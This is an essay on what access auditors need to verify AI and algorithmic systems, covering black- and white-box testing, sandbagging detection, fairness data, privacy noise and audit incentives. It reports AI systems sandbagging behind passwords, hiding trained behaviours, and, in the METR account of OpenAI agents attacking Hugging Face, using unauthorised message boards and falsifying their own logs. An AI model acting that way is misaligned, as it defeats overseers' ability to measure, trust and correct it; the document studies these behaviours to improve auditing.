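Black-box testing can reveal a failure, but no finite number of queries can prove that none exists. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only ask it questions can collect hundreds of conversations in which it doesn't. With white-box access, the auditor can also search the model's activations for signs of whether the user sounded conservative or liberal. If there are none, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. This is better evidence, though methods for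 reading activations are still imperfect.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors judge how the developer acted and where a problem came from. For instance, researchers who searched widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed.

Researchers don't use these labels consistently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class some further training as "grey-box", meaning partial access to a model's internals, while Casper and colleagues put it closer to white-box. A law that required only "white-box access" would therefore lead to disputes about what it covered. Draft EU rules avoid this by listing what the Commission may demand. According to the Future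 of Life Institute (2026), the list includes model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a developer's own employees have.

### Grading an audit by its access

Charnock and colleagues grade access to the model, access to information, and the time allowed. The EU's code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week they can run existing tests, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

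The paper proposes three levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability might need partial access to internals and substantial information. Full access would suit a model whose release depends on the audit's result. The authors believe these levels match the code's three descriptions of appropriate access ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative"), but the code doesn't define those terms this way.

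Brundage and colleagues grade the confidence that an audit of a whole company can justify:

| Assurance | Typical access | Duration | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Queries to several versions of a model, plus some internal information | Weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to bring out |
| Moderate | Some model internals, safety documents, staff interviews | Months | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
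| High | All models, records and relevant staff | Several years | Deception by a company that exploits every remaining gap |
| Very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Continuous | Very little, if the verification tools work |

In January 2026 they considered only the first level achievable straight away, with the second to follow within months. The top two depended on technology that didn't yet exist.

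A pilot that began the next month involved more access than most earlier assessments. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, which nobody could have reached by querying the public products: AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge.

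### Checking that a model is below the danger threshold

Suppose the danger threshold is 20% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and a developer reports that its new model completed 12 out of 100. Luck in the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain a score that low, but the auditor still has to find out whether 12% reflects what the model can do.

With black-box access, the auditor can rerun the tasks, then try other prompts and better tools. If one of them raises the score to 31%, the claim is false. If none does, the auditor knows only that the model can complete at least 12% of the tasks, since an untried prompt might work much better.

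Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how large that gap can be. They took a small open model that scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge and tried eight methods of removing that knowledge. The most successful method cut the score to 26%, about what guessing would produce. The best of five attacks through the model's inputs raised it only to 28%, even though two of the five used gradients to choose the wording. An auditor who could only query the model would therefore have passed it, although altering its internals raised the score to 66%.

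In the cyberattack case, the auditor could train the model briefly on a few solved tasks from outside the test, then run the test again. If the score rose from 12% to 45%, the model very likely had most of the ability already, because a few examples are not enough to teach it.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. It identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging.

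The second team then got permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it also improved some honest models, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Models with passwords may also be easier to unlock than ones that learn to hide their abilities another way.

These false alarms are a serious problem for anyone trying to show that a model is sandbagging, but less so for someone checking whether it exceeds a threshold. Suppose a model that isn't sandbagging rises from 12% to 24% after a little training. If customers can download the weights or train the model themselves, they can reach 24% too, and the regulator should probably treat the model as over the limit. If they can only query it, the 24% is a cautious estimate of what a better prompt might achieve. Che and colleagues found that retraining usually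 brought out more capability than the best input attack did. The law would have to specify which score counts.

The auditor also needs the training records, because training on the test's tasks can make the score too high or too low. If the records show that 10 of the 12 solved tasks were in the training data with their solutions, the model is probably less capable than its score suggests. If they show instead that the developer trained the model to refuse 40 of the 100 tasks, then all 12 successes came from the other 60. At that 20% success rate, the model is no longer below the limit.

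Test questions do leak into training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish their training data. At least 49.5% of one logic test appeared there word for word, an error the makers have since fixed. Every problem in a programming test had at least one equivalent in the data, often in different words, and no standard filter caught more than 6.5% of these equivalents. *Gaperon* (2025) found 24% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam, in the training data of an earlier model in the family, OLMo 2, compared with 1% for OLMo 2's predecessor.

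An auditor without the records can look for signs of a leak. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) ask a model to predict words in a document, first with only that document and then with similar documents added. The extra documents usually help with unfamiliar text but can disrupt recall of text the model has memorised. On open models with known training data, the method identified about 89% of the datasets a model had seen and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others.

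That is good for a method that needs only queries, but it tests a dataset as a whole and can't identify which of 100 tasks leaked. Its results on closed commercial models are only exploratory. Developers might also hide signs of a leak, even by accident. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that further reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, helped conceal leaked questions from detection methods.

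An auditor could use internal test logs to check whether the developer ran the test once or picked the best of ten runs. Even with all this access, the auditor could report only that several serious attempts had failed to raise the score above 20%.

### What fairness auditors lose without individual records

Audits of lenders and employers need good data about people more than they need model weights. For privacy reasons, organisations often offer auditors summaries, trimmed files or artificial records instead. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how much this matters by simulating audits of two models they had built from real public data. One predicted reoffending, using records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia. The other predicted who had public health insurance, using records of 221,702 people in New York State.

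They trained each model on 70% of the records and audited it with the rest, repeating this over 100 random splits. An audit with complete records gave a range for the gap between racial groups. They then made the data worse in various ways and counted how many of the new estimates fell inside that range. Since the original gaps were fairly small, they also created versions of the data with a large gap, which gave these results:

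| What the auditor received | Parole estimates inside the range | Insurance estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for each group, with random noise added for privacy | 100% | 100% |
| 30% of the individual records | 65% | 64% |
| Records without the six least important variables | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Records missing 5% of the most important values for the disadvantaged group | Under 1% | 5% |
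| Synthetic records | Under 1% | Under 1% |

An estimate outside the range can still point in the right direction, so these figures aren't rates of wrong verdicts. But when the true gap in the parole model was seven percentage points, the model appeared to disadvantage the wrong group in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500.

Synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble those of real people, did worst. The process tends to reduce the differences between groups, and one of the four generators tested made the groups look equal however large the real gap was.

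Missing variables caused problems when the auditor had to run the trimmed records through the model, because the resulting decisions differed from the original ones about the real people. An auditor who can't query the model can try to rebuild it from the records, but for the parole model this would have taken about 160% more data to be similarly reliable.

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) conclude in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, a summary for general readers, that incomplete data tends to understate disparities, so a disparity found in imperfect data should be taken seriously. This is mostly sensible, but in their own simulations, the audit found a nonexistent disparity when the model treated the groups equally and values were missing mainly for the disadvantaged group.

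Group totals can be surprisingly useful in an audit, and can be enough for a legal case. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the childcare benefit algorithm using only counts of right and wrong decisions for each group, and these counts served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government. But an auditor who has only totals can't investigate why a gap between groups exists or check a group that nobody counted separately. Zaccour and colleagues want organisations to publish totals as a minimum and also give auditors the individual records.

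The simulations assumed that the auditor knew everyone's race and true outcome. Real auditors often know neither.

### The case for stopping at black-box access

Charnock and colleagues favour expanding deep access but accept that an evaluator could leak trade secrets, work out a model's size from the probabilities it assigns to words, or misuse a version without safeguards. Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release. The model may also change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer apply to the version on sale.

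Industry groups prefer to decide case by case. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate". With Google's support, RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, drew up a matrix of access types and their security risks.

Some experimental evidence also favours black-box methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and to deny them when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses. With an ordinary chat interface, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tools, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, raised this to between 52% and 58%. Tools for reading or adjusting activations did worse than these black-box tools, and one of them cut the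 success rate to 22.3%.

This is a fair reason not to assume that an auditor with more access will find more. However, the black-box tools did much worse on the models trained hardest not to confess. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar pattern in its own test models, where black-box audits succeeded more often the more readily a model stated its planted bias. Auditors should worry most about models that hide things well. The agent in *AuditBench* also couldn't retrain its target models, although retraining was the most useful method in the sandbagging game.

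Casper and colleagues respond to the security objection by proposing ways to give auditors deep access without handing over the model. An auditor could develop tests on a mock version and send them to the developer to run on the real one, or work in a secure room at the company. They argue that the remaining risk could be comparable to the risk from employees, whom rival companies regularly try to recruit. Software for flexible remote access still needs work, so the secure room is probably more practical for now.

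The case for black-box access is convincing when a standard concerns average performance on a narrow task. NIST can count a facial recognition program's mistakes without knowing how the program works, and the Oxford team's most reliable audits used only the models' outputs and complete records. The case is weak when a standard requires that a model lack a dangerous ability, because the auditor then has to rule out successes that nobody has seen.

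Querying the model does little to show whether a company followed a rule about process. An inspector checking whether a company ran its yearly test needs the company's records. Written policies alone aren't enough. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that auditors with restricted access can confirm what a policy is meant to do but not whether it works.

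| Kind of standard | Example | Least access that can verify it | What the auditor still can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The company tests its system every year and corrects the faults it finds | Outside-the-box: test logs, internal records and staff interviews | The company followed every step, but its tests measured the wrong thing |
| Performance | Wrongful refusals stay below 5% in every group | Black-box access to the model or its past decisions, plus complete individual records | Errors that no record captures, such as refused applicants who would have repaid |
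| Absence of a capability | The model can complete fewer than 20% of a set of cyberattack tasks | Enough white-box access to train the model further, plus training records and internal test results | An ability that no current method brings out |

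## What keeps auditors from data and models

Companies have legal and commercial reasons to withhold model internals, training records and test logs from auditors, and some of this evidence may be gone before an auditor asks for it. The fullest public account of the problem is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026.

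### METR's six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers, it agreed to let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for two days. OpenAI chose the period they would investigate, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions.

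The agreement excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the attackers got, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and whether the planned fixes would work. The dates it covered also excluded a good deal of earlier and later activity. By OpenAI's account, agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

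The team read unredacted transcripts, which are records of everything an agent did and reasoned, and talked to nine OpenAI researchers. It could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. It couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, reportedly for its own researchers too.

Two days turned out to be far too short, and OpenAI invited the team back twice.

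| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity they covered | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | Unknown | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later count | Clearer, but important events could be missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% | A nearly complete chronology |

The team discovered the gap itself during the second visit, when it looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack and found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample, confirmed the problem and collected a much fuller set.

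METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their activity seemed aimed more at learning how the test's scoring program worked than at stealing the answers. The team learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. If OpenAI had kept the team to the original two days, the public report would have lacked that finding.

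METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have an AI model read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. That is about $300 per transcript, ten times what Boston lenders spent on each mortgage file in the Boston Fed's survey, although some of the credits paid for analysing the message board.

Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the model METR used for its review, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR attributes about 5% of the attacking agents to Sol itself. The team noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it summarised a malicious code submission without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. METR didn't catch Sol lying but couldn't rule it out. A rival company's model would have been more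 independent, but using one would probably have required OpenAI to let confidential transcripts leave its own systems.

### What voluntary access can and can't do

OpenAI handed over the inquiry's first transcripts within days, while Europe's legal route to platform data had produced no approvals almost eleven months after it opened. OpenAI also kept adding data when the team explained what was missing, and METR calls the inquiry an excellent precedent.

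But OpenAI could have stopped at any point. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company whether it had denied the investigators anything. The letter cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The agreed period was actually 18 days, but the team saw just one transcript from before the final week. The letter also describes nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, which outside researchers had found on an abandoned German website. Blumenthal wants Congress to make independent audits mandatory.

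METR depends on good relations with developers, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators again. It admits that this concern influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Auditors with a statutory right of access, like those Illinois will have from 2028, should have less reason to worry about being invited back.

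### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees willing to answer questions. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the inquiry, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

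Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He says "talking to METR was my job". Wang says the company objected to her access to an executive's email. She says it had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the company to remove it. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

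OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack, and it hasn't published details that would let outsiders decide between the two accounts.

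The three wrote in a joint letter that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI still works with METR, which is one of four organisations in the on-site pilot that the company announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The fear about access is harder to dismiss, because researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the pilot falls far short of what the company had promised.

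Whatever the true reason, an employee who has watched this happen may well say less to the next auditor. A written list of what staff may discuss, agreed before the audit starts, would protect both employees and the company's secrets. A law could also ban retaliation against staff who keep to the list.

### Logs that are missing or false

OpenAI's records had several gaps. On 6 July, while fixing a security problem, the company replaced the internal service that agents had been using to communicate, which erased every message they had left there. Many transcripts lacked short stretches because the agents' computing environments had reset, and none had times for individual actions. Over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified commands, although METR found only small, obvious falsifications that agents had made as experiments.

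The usual remedy is a tamper-evident log. Each new entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and an auditor who holds a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. Companies could send the latest hash to an outsider every hour at almost no cost.

This would have protected the message board data. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, so METR couldn't rule out later edits. But this would have done little about the falsified commands, because the record showed one command while the agent's environment ran another, and the log would have preserved the false entry. Preventing that requires recording the commands that actually run, from a machine the agents can't reach.

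### Evidence spread over several companies

The attack passed through OpenAI's systems, a test environment that another company's customer had set up on the cloud host Modal, and Hugging Face's servers. METR had an agreement only with OpenAI. It relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own timelines for some technical details and could not collect the files that agents had exchanged through outside services.

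Audits of ordinary hiring software have the same difficulty. The vendor controls the model, the employer knows whom it hired, and a cloud company may store the logs. New York City makes the employer responsible for the audit, but that doesn't give the employer access to the vendor's model.

Contracts are the best remedy so far. An employer can refuse to buy a tool unless the vendor promises to cooperate with auditors and to require the same of its own suppliers. The AI Act requires something similar for high-risk systems. Their makers must have written agreements with most suppliers on what information and technical access the suppliers will provide. But a small employer may not have the bargaining power to insist on such terms, and no contract covers a stranger's server that an agent breaks into. For break-ins like this, only a public investigator with the power to demand records from every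 company involved could collect all the evidence.

### Deadlines that decide the findings

In 2025 OpenAI asked METR to review OpenAI's methods for testing whether criminals could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous uses. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI would consider only those it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. The agreed scope therefore excluded recommendations for longer work, such as three months of new experiments.

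According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full inquiry into an incident like the Hugging Face attack could take weeks or months. The newer pilots at OpenAI allow more time. Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and six people from Apollo Research have four months.

Giving auditors more time doesn't help much if the company spends most of it preparing the data. METR received its most useful dataset 17 days after its inquiry began, and had two days on site to analyse it. The time allowed for an audit should therefore start when the auditor has data complete enough to use, with a short initial report for anything the public needs to know sooner.

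### Limits on what auditors may publish

OpenAI agreed to let METR describe the inquiry's general scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR's private version had over 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details such as how often the agents' environments reset.

METR addressed this by stating on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Such a statement takes little effort and is useful because readers at least learn the auditor's opinion of what they can't see. Apollo Research has since negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, as its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. Neither arrangement prevents a company from removing an embarrassing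 fact that it calls confidential.

The timing of an audit's publication can matter as much as its content. In September 2026 OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. Software researchers commonly give a company 90 days, then publish whether or not it has fixed the flaw. Audit contracts should set a similar limit and name a neutral person to settle disputes over redactions.

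### Trade secrets and stolen models

Houston's school district used scores from the software company SAS to judge its teachers, and could dismiss them over poor results. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor their expert could recalculate a score. The teachers claimed that this violated their right to fair procedure, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed that claim to go to trial. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

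A trade secret rarely justifies keeping out an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement. Courts routinely let experts see secret material under such terms, and the auditor can publish a conclusion without revealing the secret. The Houston settlement suggests a good rule for when a company still refuses access: no one should use a system for serious decisions about people if it can't be checked.

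The fear of theft is better founded when an auditor asks for a copy of the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them online, and Meta had no way to recall them. A leaked model is more serious than a leaked report because anyone who has the weights can train away the safeguards.

Auditors usually don't need to copy the weights. They can work at the company, as METR did, or send training examples through an interface that retrains the model on the developer's computers and returns only the test results. The interface allows retraining tests that bring out hidden abilities, but auditors can't closely study the model's activations unless it supports that too.

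### Auditing for race without data on race

US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race, except for certain loans such as mortgages. A car lender may therefore have complete records of its decisions and still be unable to tell an auditor how many Black applicants it refused. European data protection law also restricts the use of data on race. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, but this doesn't help if the company never collected the data.

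Auditors often estimate race from surnames and addresses. Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 of the country's Black residents but 1 in every 100,000 of its white residents. The chance that the applicant is Black is then:

(0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%

The auditor counts this person's application as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one, rather than labelling the person as Black. In 2013 US regulators used this kind of estimate against the car lender Ally, which agreed to pay $98 million. Lenders complained that the method overstated disparities. It can also understate them, for instance if most of the Black applicants a lender refuses live in white neighbourhoods.

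Airbnb tried another approach, giving an outside contractor guests' first names and profile photos without their booking records. The contractor recorded what race a host would probably perceive, and Airbnb then combined these labels with booking results in a form meant to prevent anyone from identifying individuals. It reported in 2022 that guests perceived as Black had succeeded in 91.4% of booking attempts in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. This method can measure discrimination by people who see a photo, but it wouldn't help much with a model that doesn't use photos. For lenders, the most accurate solution is probably to let applicants voluntarily state their race to an independent body, which would give auditors the results for each group without giving the lender any information about individuals.

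### Researchers whom nobody invited

Some of the most useful audits start without the company's permission. Researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying that the extension broke its rules and that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obliged it to act. An FTC official replied publicly that the order did not require this.

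Researchers also used to risk prosecution. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and prosecutors could argue that this included breaking a website's terms of service. In 2020 a federal judge rejected that reading in a case brought by academics who wanted to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination. The Supreme Court interpreted the Act more narrowly the next year, and since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But a company can still sue a researcher for breach of contract, or end a study of a closed AI model by closing the researcher's account.

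Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, AI companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on reporting flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, they would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, an independent body such as a university could decide who qualifies.

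Someone trying to build a weapon could claim to be testing the model. To address this, Longpre and colleagues propose vetting people in advance and judging their conduct afterwards, so a researcher who published working instructions for an attack would lose the protection. This seems workable for studies of bias, privacy or copyright, but a company has good reason to insist on checking identities before anyone tests a model for biological weapons risks.

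A company can also withdraw its promise to protect researchers by rewriting its terms of service. A statute would be harder to change, and could protect researchers from the companies least likely to make such a promise voluntarily. The European Commission's decision against X already gives qualified researchers some of this protection on large platforms.

### Secure rooms and visiting code

In a secure room, the auditor works on the company's computers, which have no open connection to the outside, and staff check whatever the auditor takes out. A remote environment applies the same controls while the auditor works from elsewhere. Both protect secrets well and let the auditor explore the data. METR noticed that its data were incomplete by exploring them.

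Auditors who can see evidence only at a company's offices can't easily go back to it. METR finished much of its report away from OpenAI's offices, and it says in several footnotes that it could no longer check a detail. For example, it could not confirm whether one agent went through with an experiment that would probably have made it fail its own task. A company could easily fix this by continuing on-site access until the auditor publishes.

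In a more restrictive method, the auditor sends code to be run on the company's data. The company provides an artificial dataset with the same structure as the real one, and the auditor uses it to write and test a program. Company staff read the program, run it on the real data and return only the result. OpenMined, a non-profit, has built software for this, and outside researchers used it in a pilot to study recommendation systems at LinkedIn and Dailymotion without receiving users' records.

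This works for a question the auditor can specify in advance, such as the wrongful-refusal rate for each group. It is much less useful for an investigation, since nobody could have written a program to search for the agents' message board before knowing it existed. The auditor also has to trust that the company ran the program on the complete data.

### Adding noise to protect individuals

Even a plain total can expose someone. If a lender reports 700 wrongful refusals one day and 701 after adding one applicant's record, everyone who knows whose record it was learns the result. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. A method M meets the definition if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible answers S:

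Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is 0.5, no answer can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with a person's record as without it. For a simple count, the company can achieve this by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, here 2. The noisy count then falls within about 6 of the true count 95% of the time.

| What the auditor asks | True answer | Range after adding noise |
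|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals among all creditworthy applicants | 700 of 9,500 (7.4%) | 7.3% to 7.4% |
| Wrongful refusals in a group of 40 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 2.5% to 32.5% |
| The first question, as one of 20 that share the same ε | 700 of 9,500 (7.4%) | 6.1% to 8.6% |

The noise hardly matters for a large group, which fits the Oxford simulations, where noisy totals gave reliable results. But it can hide serious discrimination against small groups. Each further question also uses up some of the protection, so an auditor may run out of questions before following up a suspicious figure.

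Adding noise to a dataset also doesn't verify that the underlying data are right. Facebook gave academics a huge dataset on shared links, protected by differential privacy, but in 2021 it admitted that the figures had left out about half of its American users. A researcher in Italy noticed the error only because the figures didn't match another report Facebook had published.

### Proving which model produced an answer

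An auditor who queries a model over the internet can't tell whether the developer has substituted a safer one. To rule this out, the developer can first publish a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced it. The auditor can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the weights.

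Generating the proof is slow. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's system zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that speed, proving one pass for each of the 1,540 cyberattack tasks in the earlier example would take 16 days, and an agent needs thousands of passes to complete a realistic task. Newer systems are probably faster, but for now it makes more sense to prove a few randomly chosen answers than a whole test.

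Special chips can do something similar at far lower cost by signing a statement of which program and model they ran. The auditor then has to trust the chip and whoever has physical access to it, which during an audit would be the developer or its cloud host. In October 2025, researchers with physical access used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the secret keys that some of these chips depend on.

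Both methods show only that a particular model gave a particular answer. To check whether customers receive the same model, an auditor would also have to request proofs for randomly chosen answers from the public service. Neither method can show whether the model performed below its full ability.

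## Who may audit, who pays, and by what rules

An auditor with access to every file and log can still write a misleading report. In most markets the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again, so an auditor who reports too many faults may lose the client. Some resist that pressure, as FTI Consulting did when it failed Pornhub two years in a row. Measuring how often auditors give in requires repeating many audits and comparing the results.

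### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator.

Many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements, because a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800) and plants paid 24,000 on average. The written rules nevertheless looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

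From a group of 473 plants around the state's two largest cities, the researchers and the regulator randomly chose 233 and moved them to a new system for 2009 and 2010.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Fee | Negotiated with the plant | 45,000 rupees from a central fund |
| Checks on the auditor | Nobody verified the readings | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
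| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how well readings matched the repeats |

The colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system. In 29% of these cases, auditors had reported a reading as within the legal limit when it wasn't. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network behind the study. Auditors reported particle readings just below the limit at nearly three-quarters of plants, when only 19% had readings in that range.

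Under the new system, false passes fell by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from better firms. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses had a separate effect.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary), or by 28% in J-PAL's account. Capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers believe those readings were genuine. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Under the old system, 57% of readings were within the legal limits. The share under the new system was less than three percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

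The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed the behaviour of the plants that risked severe penalties.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors would pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work, and they would skip measurements if the fee didn't cover the cost, even if the state assigned them at random. The study also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the checkers might have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth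 $7,300.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed price, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The plant can therefore no longer shop around for an auditor or bargain over the fee.

### What carries over to AI

The bias also appears outside Indian factories. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which applies the Gujarat result to AI, cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits that found inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Auditors also tend to favour clients they hope to sell other services to. But an auditor who returns every year gets to know the company, and METR needed three visits before it understood what OpenAI's agents had done.

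The Gujarat system would transfer fairly easily to the forty lenders in the earlier example. A supervisor could assign auditors at random, pay them from a levy on all forty, and have someone else recount 300 files at each of eight lenders. The recounts would cost $72,000 at $30 a file, which is what Boston lenders spent in the 1990s survey. If everyone used the same method to estimate who would have repaid, 300 files would be enough to expose an auditor who reported a wrongful-refusal rate of 4% when the true rate was 11%.

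Random rechecks would be much harder to apply to audits of the most advanced models, partly because there are so few of these models. If each audit has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten audits has an 89% chance of facing at least one recheck, while an auditor with a single client has a 20% chance.

AI test results are also harder to repeat than Gujarat's measurements, which checkers repeated with the same equipment as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks. Two honest evaluators could easily score the same model at 12% and 31% on a set of cyberattack tasks because one of them found better prompts. A bonus for matching the checker's result would discourage the extra effort that uncovers hidden abilities. It would be safer to recheck the parts that should come out the same each time, such as whether the auditor really ran the tests and reported all of them.

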